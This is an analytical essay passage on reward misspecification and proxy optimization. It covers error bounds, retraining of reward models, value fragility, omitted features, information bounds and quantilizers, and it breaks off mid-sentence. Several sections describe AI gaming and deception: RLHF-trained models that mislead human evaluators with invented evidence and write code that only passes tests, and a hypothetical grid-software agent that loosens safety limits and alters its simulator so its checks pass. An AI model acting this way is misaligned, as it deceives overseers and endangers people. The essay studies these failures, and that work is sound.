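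The same reasoning gives a limit for reward errors. Suppose the world model is exact, but the reward for any action in any situation may be wrong by up to η. Each step then distorts the value of a policy by at most η, with later steps counting for less, so the total distortion is at most

η(1 + γ + γ² + …) = ηh

No inversion is larger than ε as long as ηh is at most ε. With a tolerance of ε = 1 and a reward error of η = 0.01, the planner can look 100 steps ahead, compared with 11 for a transition error of 0.01. This limit is also exact. If one dish is worth 0.51 a day and another 0.50, and the proxy swaps their values, the inversion at a horizon of 100 is exactly 1.

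| Effective horizon | Largest distortion from a transition error of 0.01 | Largest distortion from a reward error of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 1.0 | 0.11 |
| 100 | 49.7 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 909 | 10 |

A reward error of 0.01 distorts a policy's value by at most 1% of the most a policy can earn, however far ahead the planner looks. A transition error of 0.01 can distort it by 9% of that maximum at a horizon of 11, by about half at 100, and by 91% at 1,000. This is because a small reward error changes the value by at most its own size at each step, whereas a small transition error can hide a risk, repeated at every step, of ending up somewhere with no further reward. In long-term planning, errors about the world are therefore more damaging than reward errors of the same size, which is the opposite of what the claimed asymmetry suggests.

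But the numbers are in different units. A transition error is a difference in probability, while a reward error is a fraction of the range between the worst and the best possible reward. An error of 0.01 may be much easier to achieve in one than in the other, and there is no general way to convert between them. A transition error of 0.01 can do as much damage as a reward error of about 0.09 at a horizon of 11, or about 0.5 at a horizon of 100. Those are worst cases, in which the mistake is irreversible. If all the states that might come next are about equally good, confusing them does almost no harm. Approximate common sense may seem harmless largely because people use it over short horizons and can recover from most of the mistakes.

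The comparison also applies only when errors are small everywhere, and training to reduce average error doesn't ensure this for either kind of model. If the canteen's proxy gives its highest rating to sugar and frying fat, its reward error on that dish is close to 1 instead of 0.01, and the guaranteed horizon shrinks to about one step. The formula shows that a planner with a long horizon needs a world model at least as accurate, in these units, as its reward function, but it doesn't show that learned objectives are safe to optimize.

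## What corrects a false belief but leaves a wrong objective in place?

A planner can exploit errors in its world model as well as errors in its objective. If a plan depends on a false belief, it fails when the agent carries it out, and the agent can see the failure. But a plan that depends on a flaw in the objective may go exactly as the agent predicted, so the outcome would not show the agent that its objective is wrong.

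In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, his list of reasons for expecting advanced AI to be lethal, Yudkowsky argues that failed predictions correct false beliefs but not wrong objectives. "When you have a wrong belief, reality hits back at your wrong predictions," he writes. A bad method of forming beliefs also keeps producing wrong predictions, so training tends to repair it. He sees no comparable pressure on a system whose goals fit the training signal in every case tested but depart from it elsewhere.

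### Surprise and cost

Suppose the canteen's menu program believes the oven can roast 200 portions of fish in an hour, when it can roast only 100. Half the fish comes out raw. The program didn't predict this, so it has evidence that one of its beliefs is false. Raw fish also scores badly on the program's own proxy, so it has a reason to fix the belief.

Now suppose the program's beliefs about the kitchen are all true, but its proxy rates sugar and frying fat highest. The dish comes out as predicted and earns the top score. The program may even have predicted that diners would leave their plates full, but full plates don't count in its score. It therefore has no prediction error or low score to correct.

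A planner that searches over many plans tends to pick ones that its world model overrates, and trying them gives it evidence exactly where the model is wrong. (Beliefs that are too pessimistic can last much longer. A manager who wrongly thinks that nobody wants soup won't serve it, and so never finds out.) The planner also tends to pick plans that its proxy objective overrates, but trying them gives it no evidence against the proxy.

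This contrast is less clear for reward models because they also predict what people will say. If the canteen asks diners about the new dish and refits the proxy to their answers, the error is an ordinary false belief and the answers correct it. So a wrong objective persists only if nobody collects new judgments, or if nobody uses them to change the score the system optimizes.

False beliefs aren't always corrected either. Somebody has to observe the outcome and still be able to act on it. If the program wrongly believes that the gas line is sound, the first test of that belief may burn the canteen down. A world model that is wrong in only a few unusual situations will produce few surprises, but each may do serious damage.

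### Soares on capabilities and alignment

Soares, in *A central AI alignment problem*, argues more broadly that capabilities generize further than alignment. He expects that an AI system will eventually become able to master fields far from its training, such as bioengineering, and that its skills will carry over to these new situations without the good behavior its developers trained into it.

Soares argues that systems trained on very different tasks learn the same lessons about how to think accurately. A simple logical structure underlies those lessons, much as arithmetic underlies countless facts about counting apples. He compares this to a well that systems slide into from many starting points. But this structure doesn't determine what a system is trying to achieve. Clear thinking helps with any goal, so getting better at it doesn't move the system's goal toward the one the developers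 intended.

Soares's evidence is human evolution. Natural selection produced hunger and sexual desire because they led our ancestors to leave more descendants. When people became able to reason about reproduction, they invented condoms. Soares adds that clever people are eager for more accurate beliefs but not eager to replace their enjoyment of good food with calculations about their number of descendants. This fits the mechanism above, since people have a reason by their own standards to correct their beliefs but no reason to adopt the goal of leaving more descendants.

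One case is weak evidence, and AI developers can watch for trouble and change the training, whereas natural selection couldn't adjust in advance for condoms. Soares grants that this gives developers a better chance. Critics also point out that GPT-3 cost millions of dollars to train but only thousands to fine-tune to summarize text, so directing a system may be cheap once it is capable.

Soares expects AI systems' behavior to look good until the leap in ability, so he doesn't count good behavior in present systems as much evidence against him. He admits that this is inconvenient, since people who doubt him now will probably have little reason to change their minds before it is too late. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* also presents the opposite case, that alignment generalizes further than capabilities, and attributes part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how closely people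 will supervise AI. That seems right, because if the world doesn't correct an objective, supervisors have to. Researchers can use current models to test how well supervisors can do this.

### Training penalizes both kinds of error

The obvious reply to Yudkowsky is that training already penalizes wrong preferences. A language model that predicts the wrong next word receives a penalty, and so does a reward model that wrongly predicts which of two answers a rater preferred. The same algorithm then adjusts both networks. Developers can also collect more examples of good behavior wherever they find a problem.

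The reply is correct about the algorithm, but the labels come from different places. A world model that predicts video is trained to match the next frame the camera recorded, while a reward model is trained to match people's choices, and people sometimes choose things they wouldn't want if they knew more. Random mistakes average out over many labels. In his essay for MIRI, Yudkowsky stresses that raters also make predictable mistakes, so the model that best predicts their ratings will have learned those mistakes too. More ratings help such a model predict raters better but don't bring it closer to what they wanted. The thumbs-up signal in the sycophantic GPT-4o update may have had this problem.

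The contrast also disappears if the agent can't act. In offline planning, a world model learns from a fixed set of recordings, and a planner optimizes against it without testing its plans. A false belief then causes no surprise or penalty, because the planner never learns what its plan would really have done. Bhamidipaty and colleagues describe the usual defenses in their paper on RENEW, a method for repairing world models. Developers lower the score of plans that enter situations where the model is uncertain, or they keep the policy close to the recorded behavior. Chatbot developers protect reward models in much the same way.

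An agent corrects a false belief by acting and then looking at the result. Planning offline only postpones the correction, since a robot with a false belief about its grasp will drop the cup when it carries out the plan, and its cameras will record the fall. But if the robot's objective was to *look* as if it had grasped the cup, the same cameras will record a success, which leaves the wrong objective in place.

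### Repairing a world model with human judgments

RENEW uses human judgment to correct a world model's beliefs. It relies on people being able to tell when a predicted video is physically impossible, even if they couldn't demonstrate the task themselves. They see two predictions and pick the more realistic one. Training then uses the Bradley–Terry formula, as for a reward model, except that each prediction's score is the log probability the world model assigns to it. The world model learns to assign more probability to the predictions people picked.

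Whether human feedback corrects a false belief depends heavily on the question people are asked. Suppose a world model wrongly predicts that an agent can walk through the walls of a maze. If people are asked which of two routes is better, they may choose the one through the wall because it is shorter, which would reinforce the error. They will reject that route if they are asked which is more realistic.

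Bhamidipaty and colleagues trained groups of three world models on 500 recorded moves each. In ten-by-ten mazes, the models predicted 87.6% of moves correctly. The researchers then added 1,600 comparisons. Spreading these evenly over the maze raised accuracy to 93.2%, while concentrating them where the three models disagreed most raised it to 97.2%. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, evenly spread comparisons made a trained model worse, while concentrated ones improved it.

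These results come from small puzzles, and a program that knew the true outcome, rather than people, did all the comparing. The researchers measured how accurate the predictions were but didn't check whether a planner stopped exploiting the model. Because the method concentrates on cases where the models disagree, it is also likely to miss a mistake that all three share.

Comparisons were also an inefficient way to learn about the world. A world model that started from nothing needed about a million of them to reach an error comparable to that from 1,000 observed moves. This makes sense, because an observed move shows what happened to every square, while a comparison only shows which of two options was chosen. A reward model has to learn from the weaker kind of evidence, because no instrument can record how good an outcome was the way a camera records where a box ended up. The thousand-to-one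 ratio doesn't carry over to reward models, though, because they output a single number instead of a whole scene and so have less to learn.

### Retraining the reward model

The closest thing to trying a plan and observing the result is to let the policy exploit the reward model, ask people to choose between the answers it now gives, and train a new reward model on their choices. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) repeated this cycle four times in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback). As in the experiment by Gao and colleagues, a larger gold model stood in for people. In each round, the current policy wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, the gold model picked the better answer in each pair, and the researchers trained a new proxy reward model on those choices and optimized the policy against it.

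Retraining helped a lot. In the first round, the gold score collapsed below zero once the policy had moved far enough from its starting point. By the fourth round, it stayed positive over the same range, and the proxy and gold scores were much closer together. Keeping the comparisons from all the rounds gave the best results, but using only the newest 1,000 also prevented the collapse, so the improvement wasn't just due to having more data. It also mattered that the new comparisons covered the kinds of answers that optimization had led to.

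Most methods gained little after the third round, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth. In every round, the proxy's scores began to diverge from the gold model's again as the policy's answers moved beyond those in the latest comparisons.

A better reward model also didn't always fix a policy that had exploited an earlier one. The most reliable method restarted every round from the original policy. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the previous round's policy, it overoptimized again in the second round, and its average gold score never rose above zero in the third or fourth. By then its answers varied much less, so training had little to select from. Developers who correct an objective late may therefore have to discard the system trained on the old one.

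Huang and colleagues propose R2M, a method that needs fewer resources because it updates only a small part of the reward model at every training step. The reward model also receives the policy's internal activations, the numbers the policy computes while processing an answer. The reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons from UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 rather than people rated the answers, rose from 72.3% to 77.4% with one policy and 78.6% with another. On a standard chat benchmark, the second policy's win rate rose from 30.2% to 38.2%.

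R2M uses no new human judgments, however. For each prompt, the reward model scores a group of answers, and training treats the highest-scoring answer as better than the lowest-scoring one. If the reward model overrates apologies, it will score an apology highest and the update will reinforce the mistake. The gain in accuracy probably comes from information in the policy's activations that the reward model had lacked, since replacing the activations with random noise removed most of the benefit. The improvement is real, but it is closer to making better use of old evidence than to getting new evidence from the world.

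### Evaluators who become easier to convince

Iterated RLHF worked in an experiment where the feedback was correct by definition. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested how well real people could judge a policy before and after training. The tasks had known answers, so the researchers could check the judges too.

In the reading task, a language model received a passage of about 5,000 tokens (roughly, word pieces) and a question with two possible answers, then picked one and argued for it. The evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, could read the passage but had only three minutes to decide which answer was right. They earned twice as much if they decided correctly. In the programming task, students had ten minutes to judge whether a program worked and could run their own tests on it.

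The researchers trained the reading model with two reward models, one trained on general chatbot preferences and the other on judgments of arguments about reading passages. They rewarded the programming model when its program passed the two simplest tests, which imitated how the students checked programs.

| Task and reward | Rise in human approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' error rate before training | Evaluators' error rate after training |
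|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Reading, judgments of arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% | 45.7% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. An error rate of 58.5% between two answers is worse than guessing at random. On questions that the reading model got wrong both before and after training with the second reward, evaluators accepted 41.0% of the wrong answers before training and 65.1% after. The trained model defended its wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. In the programming task, it wrote programs that were harder to read and passed the students' tests without being correct.

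Wen and colleagues did not set out to produce this behavior. They used ordinary kinds of reward models, including one trained on judgments of arguments by people who had no time limit. The evaluators in the experiment did have limited time, however, and might have caught more errors with an hour per question. The models were also small by current standards. Redwood Research's 2026 essay describes a similar pattern in newer and much more capable systems, but it doesn't repeat this experiment.

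The result matters for the comparison with beliefs because optimization made the check less reliable. Evaluators can change their verdict because the program has found a persuasive way to describe an oven, but the description doesn't make the oven roast more fish. If developers had retrained the reward model on these evaluators' verdicts, they would have labeled many wrong answers as correct. Inspecting the model's internal activations didn't help either. A detection method that had been almost perfect at recognizing a model deliberately trained to write flawed code did no better than chance here.

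### An objective that the agent is unsure about

Developers could instead try to give the agent its own reason to correct its objective. They would tell it that its current score is only an uncertain estimate of what matters, and that people's choices and complaints are evidence of how the estimate is wrong. The agent would then regard a mistake in the score as a false belief. It would have a reason to find out why someone is shouting "stop", and it could avoid actions whose value it was very unsure of.

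Yudkowsky's objection separates three things. U is the agent's current estimate of how good an outcome is. T is the formal target, meaning whatever the designers have defined U to be an estimate of. V is what people truly value. The amount by which the agent overrates an outcome is

U − V = (U − T) + (T − V)

As the agent gathers evidence about T, its estimate U approaches T, which reduces the first difference. No amount of this evidence reduces the second difference, because an agent that knows T exactly has no mistake about its target left to correct.

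Suppose the canteen's designers define T as the rating that diners give on their way out. A rich fried dish has a T of 7 out of 10 but a V of 4, because diners later regret it. For lentil soup, both are 6. The program initially estimates T as 8 for the fried dish, give or take 4, and 6 for the soup, give or take 1. If it subtracts the uncertainty from each estimate as a precaution, the fried dish gets 4 and the soup gets 5, so it serves soup. After a year of ratings, its estimates of T are exact and there is no uncertainty to subtract. The fried dish now gets 7 and the soup 6, so the program serves the fried dish every day, and the diners are worse off because V has fallen from 6 to 4.

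In Yudkowsky's own, more drastic example, designers define T in terms of human brains. While the AI knows little about brains, it treats spoken warnings as evidence and leaves the housecat alone. Later it scans a brain in full detail and finds that T is highest when people receive heroin. When they shout at it to stop, it learns nothing new, because it already knows T.

Caution protects people only if the agent is uncertain where U and V differ, and a strong search will look for places where they differ but the agent is confident. Keeping the agent's uncertainty high forever doesn't work well either. If no evidence can change the agent's beliefs about T, human protests can't either, so it has no reason to heed them. An agent cautious enough to avoid everything that might be bad by V may never act, and its developers would be tempted to switch the caution off in cases that seem safe.

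The proposal still has some value despite this objection. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues and by Wolf and colleagues, the gold model was the target by definition, so all the damage came from the difference between U and T, which learning can reduce. The objection also doesn't establish how large the difference between T and V is or how much harm it does. But the damage that Wen and colleagues measured came at least partly from that difference, since the evaluators approved of wrong answers.

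People outside the system can still change T. OpenAI began to withdraw its sycophantic update after three days, although the training signals had favored it. This kind of correction depends on people noticing the problem, and anything they use to notice it, such as complaints, tests or their own impressions, is also an imperfect measure of what they want. It worked for flattery, which is easy to recognize in a conversation, but most of the evaluators who read a well-argued wrong answer didn't notice the problem even with the passage in front of them.

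## Does a nearly correct objective lead to a nearly good outcome?

The harm from a wrong objective that nobody corrects depends on how bad the outcome can get. The reward-model experiments mostly ended in mild losses, such as a counseling score that fell 9% from its peak. Yudkowsky expects far worse from a powerful AI whose objective is slightly wrong. But an objective can be slightly wrong because everything in it is a little off, or because it leaves out one thing and gets the rest exactly right.

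### The claim that value is fragile

In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky argues that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless goals inherited in detail from human values shape it. He would be fine with strange beings whose pursuits he couldn't understand, and he expects something like that if things go well, but he expects a dull future if the values are wrong.

Yudkowsky's examples each remove one value and keep the others. A mind without boredom might find the best possible experience and replay it forever. A mind that wanted certain feelings, but didn't care what they were about, might feel that it had made discoveries and helped friends without doing either. A mind that placed no value on experience might make real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them, though he isn't sure this is possible. In *In Praise of Boredom*, he names sympathy, boredom and consciousness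 as the top three qualities whose loss would destroy most of the future's expected value. He thinks this is true of more than one value, but not of every value.

The essay mostly states this conclusion and leaves its defense to Yudkowsky's earlier posts. In *An Even Deeper Atheism*, Joe Carlsmith looks for a more formal argument, and the closest he has found is extremal Goodhart. If two objectives are uncorrelated outside familiar cases, the option that scores highest on the wrong one is, on average, no better than one picked at random from everything possible, and a random arrangement of matter is worth nothing to us.

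In the earlier examples, a result no better than a random pick did little harm because most of the options were ordinary. People could still eat a random dish from the canteen's cookbook for lunch, but probably not a random mixture of things from the storeroom.

Carlsmith says the argument isn't conclusive, since it doesn't explain when or why the two objectives stop agreeing. He also points out that it seems to apply to people. Some of his friends would accept endless repetition of a perfect experience, or a life of perfect experiences inside a machine. On Yudkowsky's account, these friends' ideals would destroy nearly all value. Classical utilitarians, who want the most happiness, and negative utilitarians, who want the least suffering, agree on most everyday questions. But if they could optimize the universe without limit, classical utilitarians would fill it with bliss, while negative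 utilitarians would empty it.

People might share values if they reflected for long enough, but Carlsmith considers this a convenient hypothesis that nobody has defended. Anyone who accepts the argument therefore has to explain why it doesn't apply to differences in values between humans, or conclude that most people would ruin the future by one another's standards. Carlsmith thinks many people would do far better than that. He attributes much of the danger to the assumption that a single agent takes control of everything and optimizes as hard as it can, which is frightening no matter who the agent is.

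### Typical faces and the highest-scoring face

Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, objects that Yudkowsky's examples all remove some part of human value entirely. By the same reasoning, she writes, human faces are fragile, because a face without a nose hardly looks like a face. But image generators trained on photographs don't leave out noses, and she found almost no faces with obviously strange features on a website of computer-generated portraits. A person writing down human values from memory might forget boredom, as a child drawing a face from memory might forget the nose. A model trained on many examples is more likely to get many things slightly wrong than to leave one out.

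Grace can't think of a small error of this kind that would be catastrophic. For example, an AI might value satisfaction slightly too much relative to joy, but she doubts that this would ruin the universe. Like Carlsmith, she compares the AI with other people. Humans would probably still differ in their values after long reflection, and even one person might reach different conclusions depending on how the reflection went. If an AI's values fell within that range, the future it shaped would be no worse, on average, than one shaped by other humans. What matters, then, is how close an AI's values need to be, and she says nobody knows. She makes an exception for a system that only pretends to have the values its developers intended, since its real goal could be almost anything.

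Critics of the analogy reply that the website shows typical faces, while a planner looks for the outcome with the highest score. The fair comparison is the image that a face detector rates highest, which may not look like a face. In 2015, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune reported images that people can't recognize but that neural networks label with high confidence. A network that recognizes ordinary photographs can still be badly wrong about images that no camera would produce. Mistakes in the training examples would also be harder to find for plans than for faces, because people can spot a face made of green goo at a glance but may not recognize a bad plan that looks good.

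Grace seems right that a learned objective is unlikely to omit something as basic as boredom, but her critics also seem right that an objective with nothing missing can still give its highest score to something absurd. Her analogy would work for a system that generated typical good plans, much as the website generates typical faces, but such a system would be limiting its own optimization.

### What happens to whatever an objective leaves out

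Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell studied omissions mathematically in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020). As Neth presents their model, a list of numbers describes the state of the world. Each number is a feature that matters, such as one person's well-being or the amount of beauty. The true objective depends on all the features, and the proxy on only some of them. They prove that optimization drives every omitted feature down to its lowest possible value under these conditions:

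- The proxy score rises whenever a feature it includes rises.
- Every feature uses up some of a shared, limited budget, and the cost changes smoothly, without jumps.
- Each feature has a lowest possible value.
- Optimization continues until it settles on an affordable state with the highest possible proxy score.

To prove this, suppose the highest-scoring state had an omitted feature above its minimum. Reducing that feature slightly would free some of the budget without affecting the proxy score. Using that freed budget to increase an included feature would raise the score, so the original state couldn't have been the highest-scoring one.

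The shared-budget condition is the most likely to fail. If healthier ingredients are also cheaper, making the food less healthy frees no money, and the proof no longer works. But people usually have to give up some of one good thing to get more of another.

Neth's example has two features, which the canteen can call taste and health. The true objective is their sum, neither can fall below zero, and the canteen can afford any combination that satisfies

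2^taste + 2^health ≤ 20

Each further point of either feature costs twice as much as the last. The best affordable combination is 3.32 points of each, for a total of 6.64. Suppose the canteen starts with 3 points of each, for a total of 6, and its program maximizes only taste. The program first spends the unused budget, which raises taste to 3.58 and the total to about 6.6. Then it cuts health to pay for more taste. At 4 points of taste and 2 of health, the total is back to 6. Cutting health to zero raises taste by only another quarter of a point, and the total ends at 4.25.

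In the same example, the proxy could include health but give it too little weight. The table shows the combination the program chooses for each weight.

| Weight of health in the proxy | Taste | Health | True total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | 3.32 | 3.32 | 6.64 |
| 0.9 | 3.40 | 3.24 | 6.64 |
| 0.5 | 3.74 | 2.74 | 6.47 |
| 0.1 | 4.18 | 0.86 | 5.05 |
| 0 | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

Setting the weight 10% too low reduces the canteen's total score by 0.004 points, and setting it at half the correct value reduces the total by less than 3%. Grace would expect this, and it is consistent with the earlier bound for proxies with a limited worst-case error, since a small error in the weight only slightly changes the score of every affordable menu.

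The difference is greater if the food can be harmful. Suppose health can fall to −10. The first four rows of the table stay the same, because cutting health below those levels would lower the proxy score. With a weight of zero, the program reduces health to −10, and the true total falls to −5.68. Giving up those ten points of health gains the canteen 0.07 points of taste. Here Yudkowsky's examples and Grace's doubts are both right, because slightly misjudging a value's importance does not ruin the outcome the way omitting it does.

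Small errors have mild results partly because each additional point is harder to gain than the last. If every point were equally hard to gain, even a small error in the weights could push the program to one extreme, and the further health could fall, the larger the loss would be. The example also doesn't cover a proxy that weighs taste and health correctly on ordinary menus but gives an absurdly high score to sugar and frying fat.

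### When maximizing a proxy is worse than doing nothing

Driving an omitted feature to its minimum isn't always harmful overall. If the canteen starts with only 2 points of taste and 2 of health, maximizing taste alone raises the total from 4 to 4.25. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore add a condition, Compactness, which roughly requires that no feature can keep falling forever while achievable gains in other features make up for the loss. If this condition holds, the final true value can be arbitrarily low, provided that some omitted feature can fall far enough.

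Neth thinks that Compactness is too weak, because the harm appears only if the omitted feature can fall that far. The canteen that improved from 4 to 4.25 shows this. Neth also thinks that Compactness is too strong, because it excludes any true objective that has a worst possible value. Maximizing a proxy can surely do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

He proposes two other conditions. *Minimal Balance* holds if every one of the best feasible states keeps at least one omitted feature above its minimum, in which case maximizing the proxy can't achieve the best result. *Actual Balance* holds if some omitted feature is above its minimum now, and every feasible state in which that feature is at its minimum is worse than the current state. Maximizing the proxy then eventually makes things worse than doing nothing.

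The canteen satisfies Minimal Balance wherever it starts. It satisfies Actual Balance if it starts at 3 and 3, because no menu with zero health has a total above 4.25, but not if it starts at 2 and 2. Proxies are therefore more dangerous when things are already going fairly well. Neth finds Actual Balance plausible because the world is at least somewhat well-rounded, and because proxies often omit things that matter but are hard to measure.

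The size of the loss also shows how much a better objective is worth. Maximizing taste alone leaves the canteen's total 2.4 points below the best possible, so the canteen should measure health if doing so would take less than 2.4 points off the total. Measuring isn't always possible, though, and the same difficulty affects a remedy from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell. They suggest changing the proxy over time so that it always covers the features for which a little more budget currently makes the most and the least difference, while the other features stay fixed. With 4 points of taste and 2 of health, a little extra spending buys four times as much health as taste, so the new proxy would shift money toward health. Neth objects that this requires measuring every feature and its effect on the true objective, and that someone who could do so would hardly need a proxy.

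His conditions describe where optimization ends up but not how quickly it gets there. They also apply only to proxies that ignore some features entirely. A reward model trained on human judgments may respond to every feature and still be wrong.

### How much information would a safe objective need?

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, study a broader class of proxies. They ask how much information about the designer's wishes a proxy must contain before a very capable agent can safely maximize it. They consider objectives that reward only the outcome, not the actions that led to it. These are attractive because a designer can reward an agent for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it.

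In Marklund and colleagues' model, the designer first fixes the proxy. The agent then learns how its environment works and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy score. They define a catastrophe as an expected result below some threshold between two results of ignorance. In the first, a humanoid robot controlled by a random, untrained network falls over and lies there, which is useless but leaves the world as it was. In the second, a superintelligent robot maximizes a random reward function and rearranges the world to suit it, which is probably terrible. If the threshold is high, a catastrophe may be only a little worse than leaving things alone.

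They also describe a more realistic case, in which a coding agent maintains the software of an electricity grid. Its proxy counts power outages and checks whether the code passes periodic tests in a simulator. Most outages happen because a sensor reading crosses a safety limit and equipment shuts down to prevent damage. The agent loosens the limits to reduce shutdowns and alters the simulator so the code still passes. The outage count falls while the risk of a catastrophic blackout rises. The designer could forbid both tricks after seeing them, but Marklund and colleagues think there are too many possible tricks to forbid in advance.

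Their main theorem sets a minimum on the information that a safe proxy must contain:

bits ≥ (1/p) × [t·log₂(t/b) + (1 − t)·log₂((1 − t)/(1 − b))]

Here t is the safety threshold. The baseline b is the average true value from maximizing an uninformed reward function, plus half its standard deviation. The attainability p is the chance that a fully informed agent can bring about the outcome with the best chance, averaged over all the environments the agent might be in.

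The formula is easiest to understand when every outcome is either safe, with a value of 1, or unsafe, with a value of 0. The baseline b can then be the share of outcomes that are safe. A proxy ranks the outcomes, and the agent goes down the ranking until it reaches one that is possible in its environment. If each outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being possible, the agent goes down about a million places on average. The designer doesn't know where it will stop, so safe outcomes must be common throughout the first million places. The expression in square brackets is the number of bits per place needed to raise the share of safe outcomes from b to t.

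With a threshold of 0.5, a baseline of 0.01 and an attainability of one in a million, the calculation is

0.5·log₂(0.5/0.01) + 0.5·log₂(0.5/0.99) ≈ 2.33 bits per place

This comes to about 2.33 million bits, or 0.29 megabytes, which is less than a typical phone photo. The table shows how the minimum changes with the other two numbers.

| Baseline | Attainability | Minimum information |
|---|---|---|
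| 0.01 | one in a million | 0.29 megabytes |
| one in a billion | one in a million | 1.7 megabytes |
| 0.01 | one in a billion | 291 megabytes |
| 0.01 | one in a trillion | 291 gigabytes |

Marklund and colleagues estimate far larger amounts. For the coding agent, an outcome is a complete record of future prompts, data and logs. They suppose that specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and that the designer would have to specify millions or billions of them. But the formula gives the number of bits needed to pick out a safe outcome, no matter which one. That number depends on how rare safe outcomes are, not on how long their records are. If one outcome in a hundred is safe, picking one takes fewer than seven bits, however long its record is. For it to take a terabyte, the share of safe outcomes would have to be about one in 2^(8 trillion).

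But even 0.29 megabytes could be a lot to collect. A person's choice between two answers provides at most one bit, so 2.33 million bits would take at least 2.33 million comparisons. Aouad and colleagues used at most 300,000 in their experiments. A written list of principles provides more information per minute of a person's time than comparisons do, and the text used to pre-train a language model contains vastly more than a megabyte about what people want. The theorem gives only a minimum, so a proxy that contains that much information isn't necessarily safe.

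### When similar outcomes have similar values

A share as small as 1 in 2 to the power of 8 trillion isn't absurd in itself, because nearly all possible records of a given length are random noise that a working grid would never produce. But a designer can exclude the noise with a short rule that the logs should look like those of a working grid. The theorem doesn't allow for such a rule because it assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so knowing that one outcome is good provides no information about any other, even one that differs by a single line in a log.

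If this were true, nobody could learn values from examples. Diners' opinions of a lentil soup would not help predict their opinions of the same soup with another pinch of salt. All the reward models described so far depend on similar answers having similar values, and these models generalize badly in some places but not everywhere. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption rules out generalization, yet they state that their results apply to any objective that current industrial methods produce. The theorem as proved doesn't seem to support such a broad claim.

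They extend it to allow one simple kind of generalization. The designer and the agent both know how to sort the outcomes into groups. All the outcomes in a group have the same value, while the values of different groups are independent. Information about one outcome therefore covers its whole group. The formula stays the same, except that p is now the chance that the agent can reach at least one outcome in a given group. (For simplicity, this assumes that each policy leads to a single certain outcome.)

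Marklund and colleagues argue that generalization is unlikely to reduce the information needed by much. A group of outcomes should be easier to reach than a single outcome, and so require less information, but they assume that similar outcomes are about equally attainable. In the extreme case, the outcomes in a group are either all possible or all impossible, so the group is no easier to reach than any one of its members, and the minimum remains 2.33 million bits.

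The opposite assumption gives a completely different answer. Suppose each group contains a million outcomes, and each outcome has its own independent one-in-a-million chance of being possible. The chance that at least one of them is possible is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.63

The minimum falls from 2.33 million bits to 2.33/0.63, or about 3.7 bits. Neither assumption is realistic. An exact sequence of log entries may be nearly impossible to bring about, but "the grid runs all year without a major blackout" covers a huge number of sequences, and a competent operator can achieve one of them in most environments. For broad groups like this, the second assumption seems closer to the truth. However, a very capable agent could also reach outcomes in groups nobody has thought of, and the designer's examples might say little about the value of those outcomes.

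The theorem also assumes that the outcomes people want are unrelated to the outcomes that are possible. That seems doubtful too, since people have already arranged much of the world to suit themselves, so an agent could learn something about their wishes by observing it. Marklund and colleagues mention learning from the environment as one way to reduce the burden on the designer. Other ways are to give the agent feedback while it acts or let it ask about outcomes it is unsure of, but their theorem covers only a fixed proxy.

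### Why a limited agent can still do some good

Marklund and colleagues also prove that an objective far too crude for a very capable agent can still be useful to a weaker one. They call this Goldilocks' Law. However little information the designer provides, some proxy and some positive level of optimization pressure let the agent do better than a policy chosen without that information. The main condition is that the policies that look best without any information sometimes differ in true value.

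In the proof, the proxy is a small multiple k of the true reward plus independent normal noise. The agent starts by choosing at random among the policies that look equally good, and it gradually shifts toward those with higher proxy scores. The noise is as likely to favor a bad policy as a good one, so at first it has no effect on average, while the true part of the score always pushes in the right direction. For very low pressure, the expected gain is

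gain ≈ pressure × k × variance of the policies' true values

Suppose there are two policies, worth 0.4 and 0.6, and k is 0.1. The variance is 0.01, so the gain starts at 0.001 per unit of pressure, a real but very small improvement. Under the conditions of the first theorem, enough pressure would eventually turn this improvement into a catastrophe, because noise would be the main reason the top-ranked outcome scored highest.

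The theorem guarantees only that a suitable proxy and level of pressure exist. It doesn't show that a proxy learned from human judgments has the same harmless kind of noise, and it provides no way to find the right level.

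## Can limits on optimization make an approximate objective good enough?

Even a crude proxy can do some good under weak enough optimization, so developers who can't perfect the proxy can limit the optimization instead. Practical methods either keep a system close to behavior people already trust or lower the scores of options the proxy may be wrong about. Both also rule out some good options.

### Picking at random from the best options

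Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, proposed the *quantilizer* as an alternative to maximizing (MIRI, *New paper*, 2015). It starts from a *base distribution*, the probability of each action under some trusted way of acting, such as how a person would act. The quantilizer ranks the actions by proxy score and keeps the top fraction q, measured by base probability. It then picks one of these at random, in proportion to their base probabilities. With q = 1 it samples from the base distribution, and as q shrinks toward zero it becomes a maximizer.

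Keeping only a fraction q makes each remaining action at most 1/q times as likely as before. For any kind of harm, therefore,

expected harm ≤ (1/q) × expected harm under the base distribution

If a human trader would crash the stock market one time in a million, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would do so at most one time in ten thousand. The designers only need a base distribution in which harmful actions are rare, so they don't have to know which trades are dangerous or mention crashes in the proxy.

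The nearly perfect proxy from the earlier comparison shows how much q matters. It scores 999 of every 1,000 options exactly right but scores the remaining one 6, when it is worth −5.

| q | Share of choices that are flawed | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.0 |
| 0.1 | 1% | 1.7 |
| 0.02 | 5% | 2.1 |
| 0.01 | 10% | 1.9 |
| 0.002 | 50% | −0.8 |
| 0.001 | 100% | −5.0 |

At q = 0.01, flawed options make up a tenth of the top hundredth, and the other options there are worth 2.70 on average:

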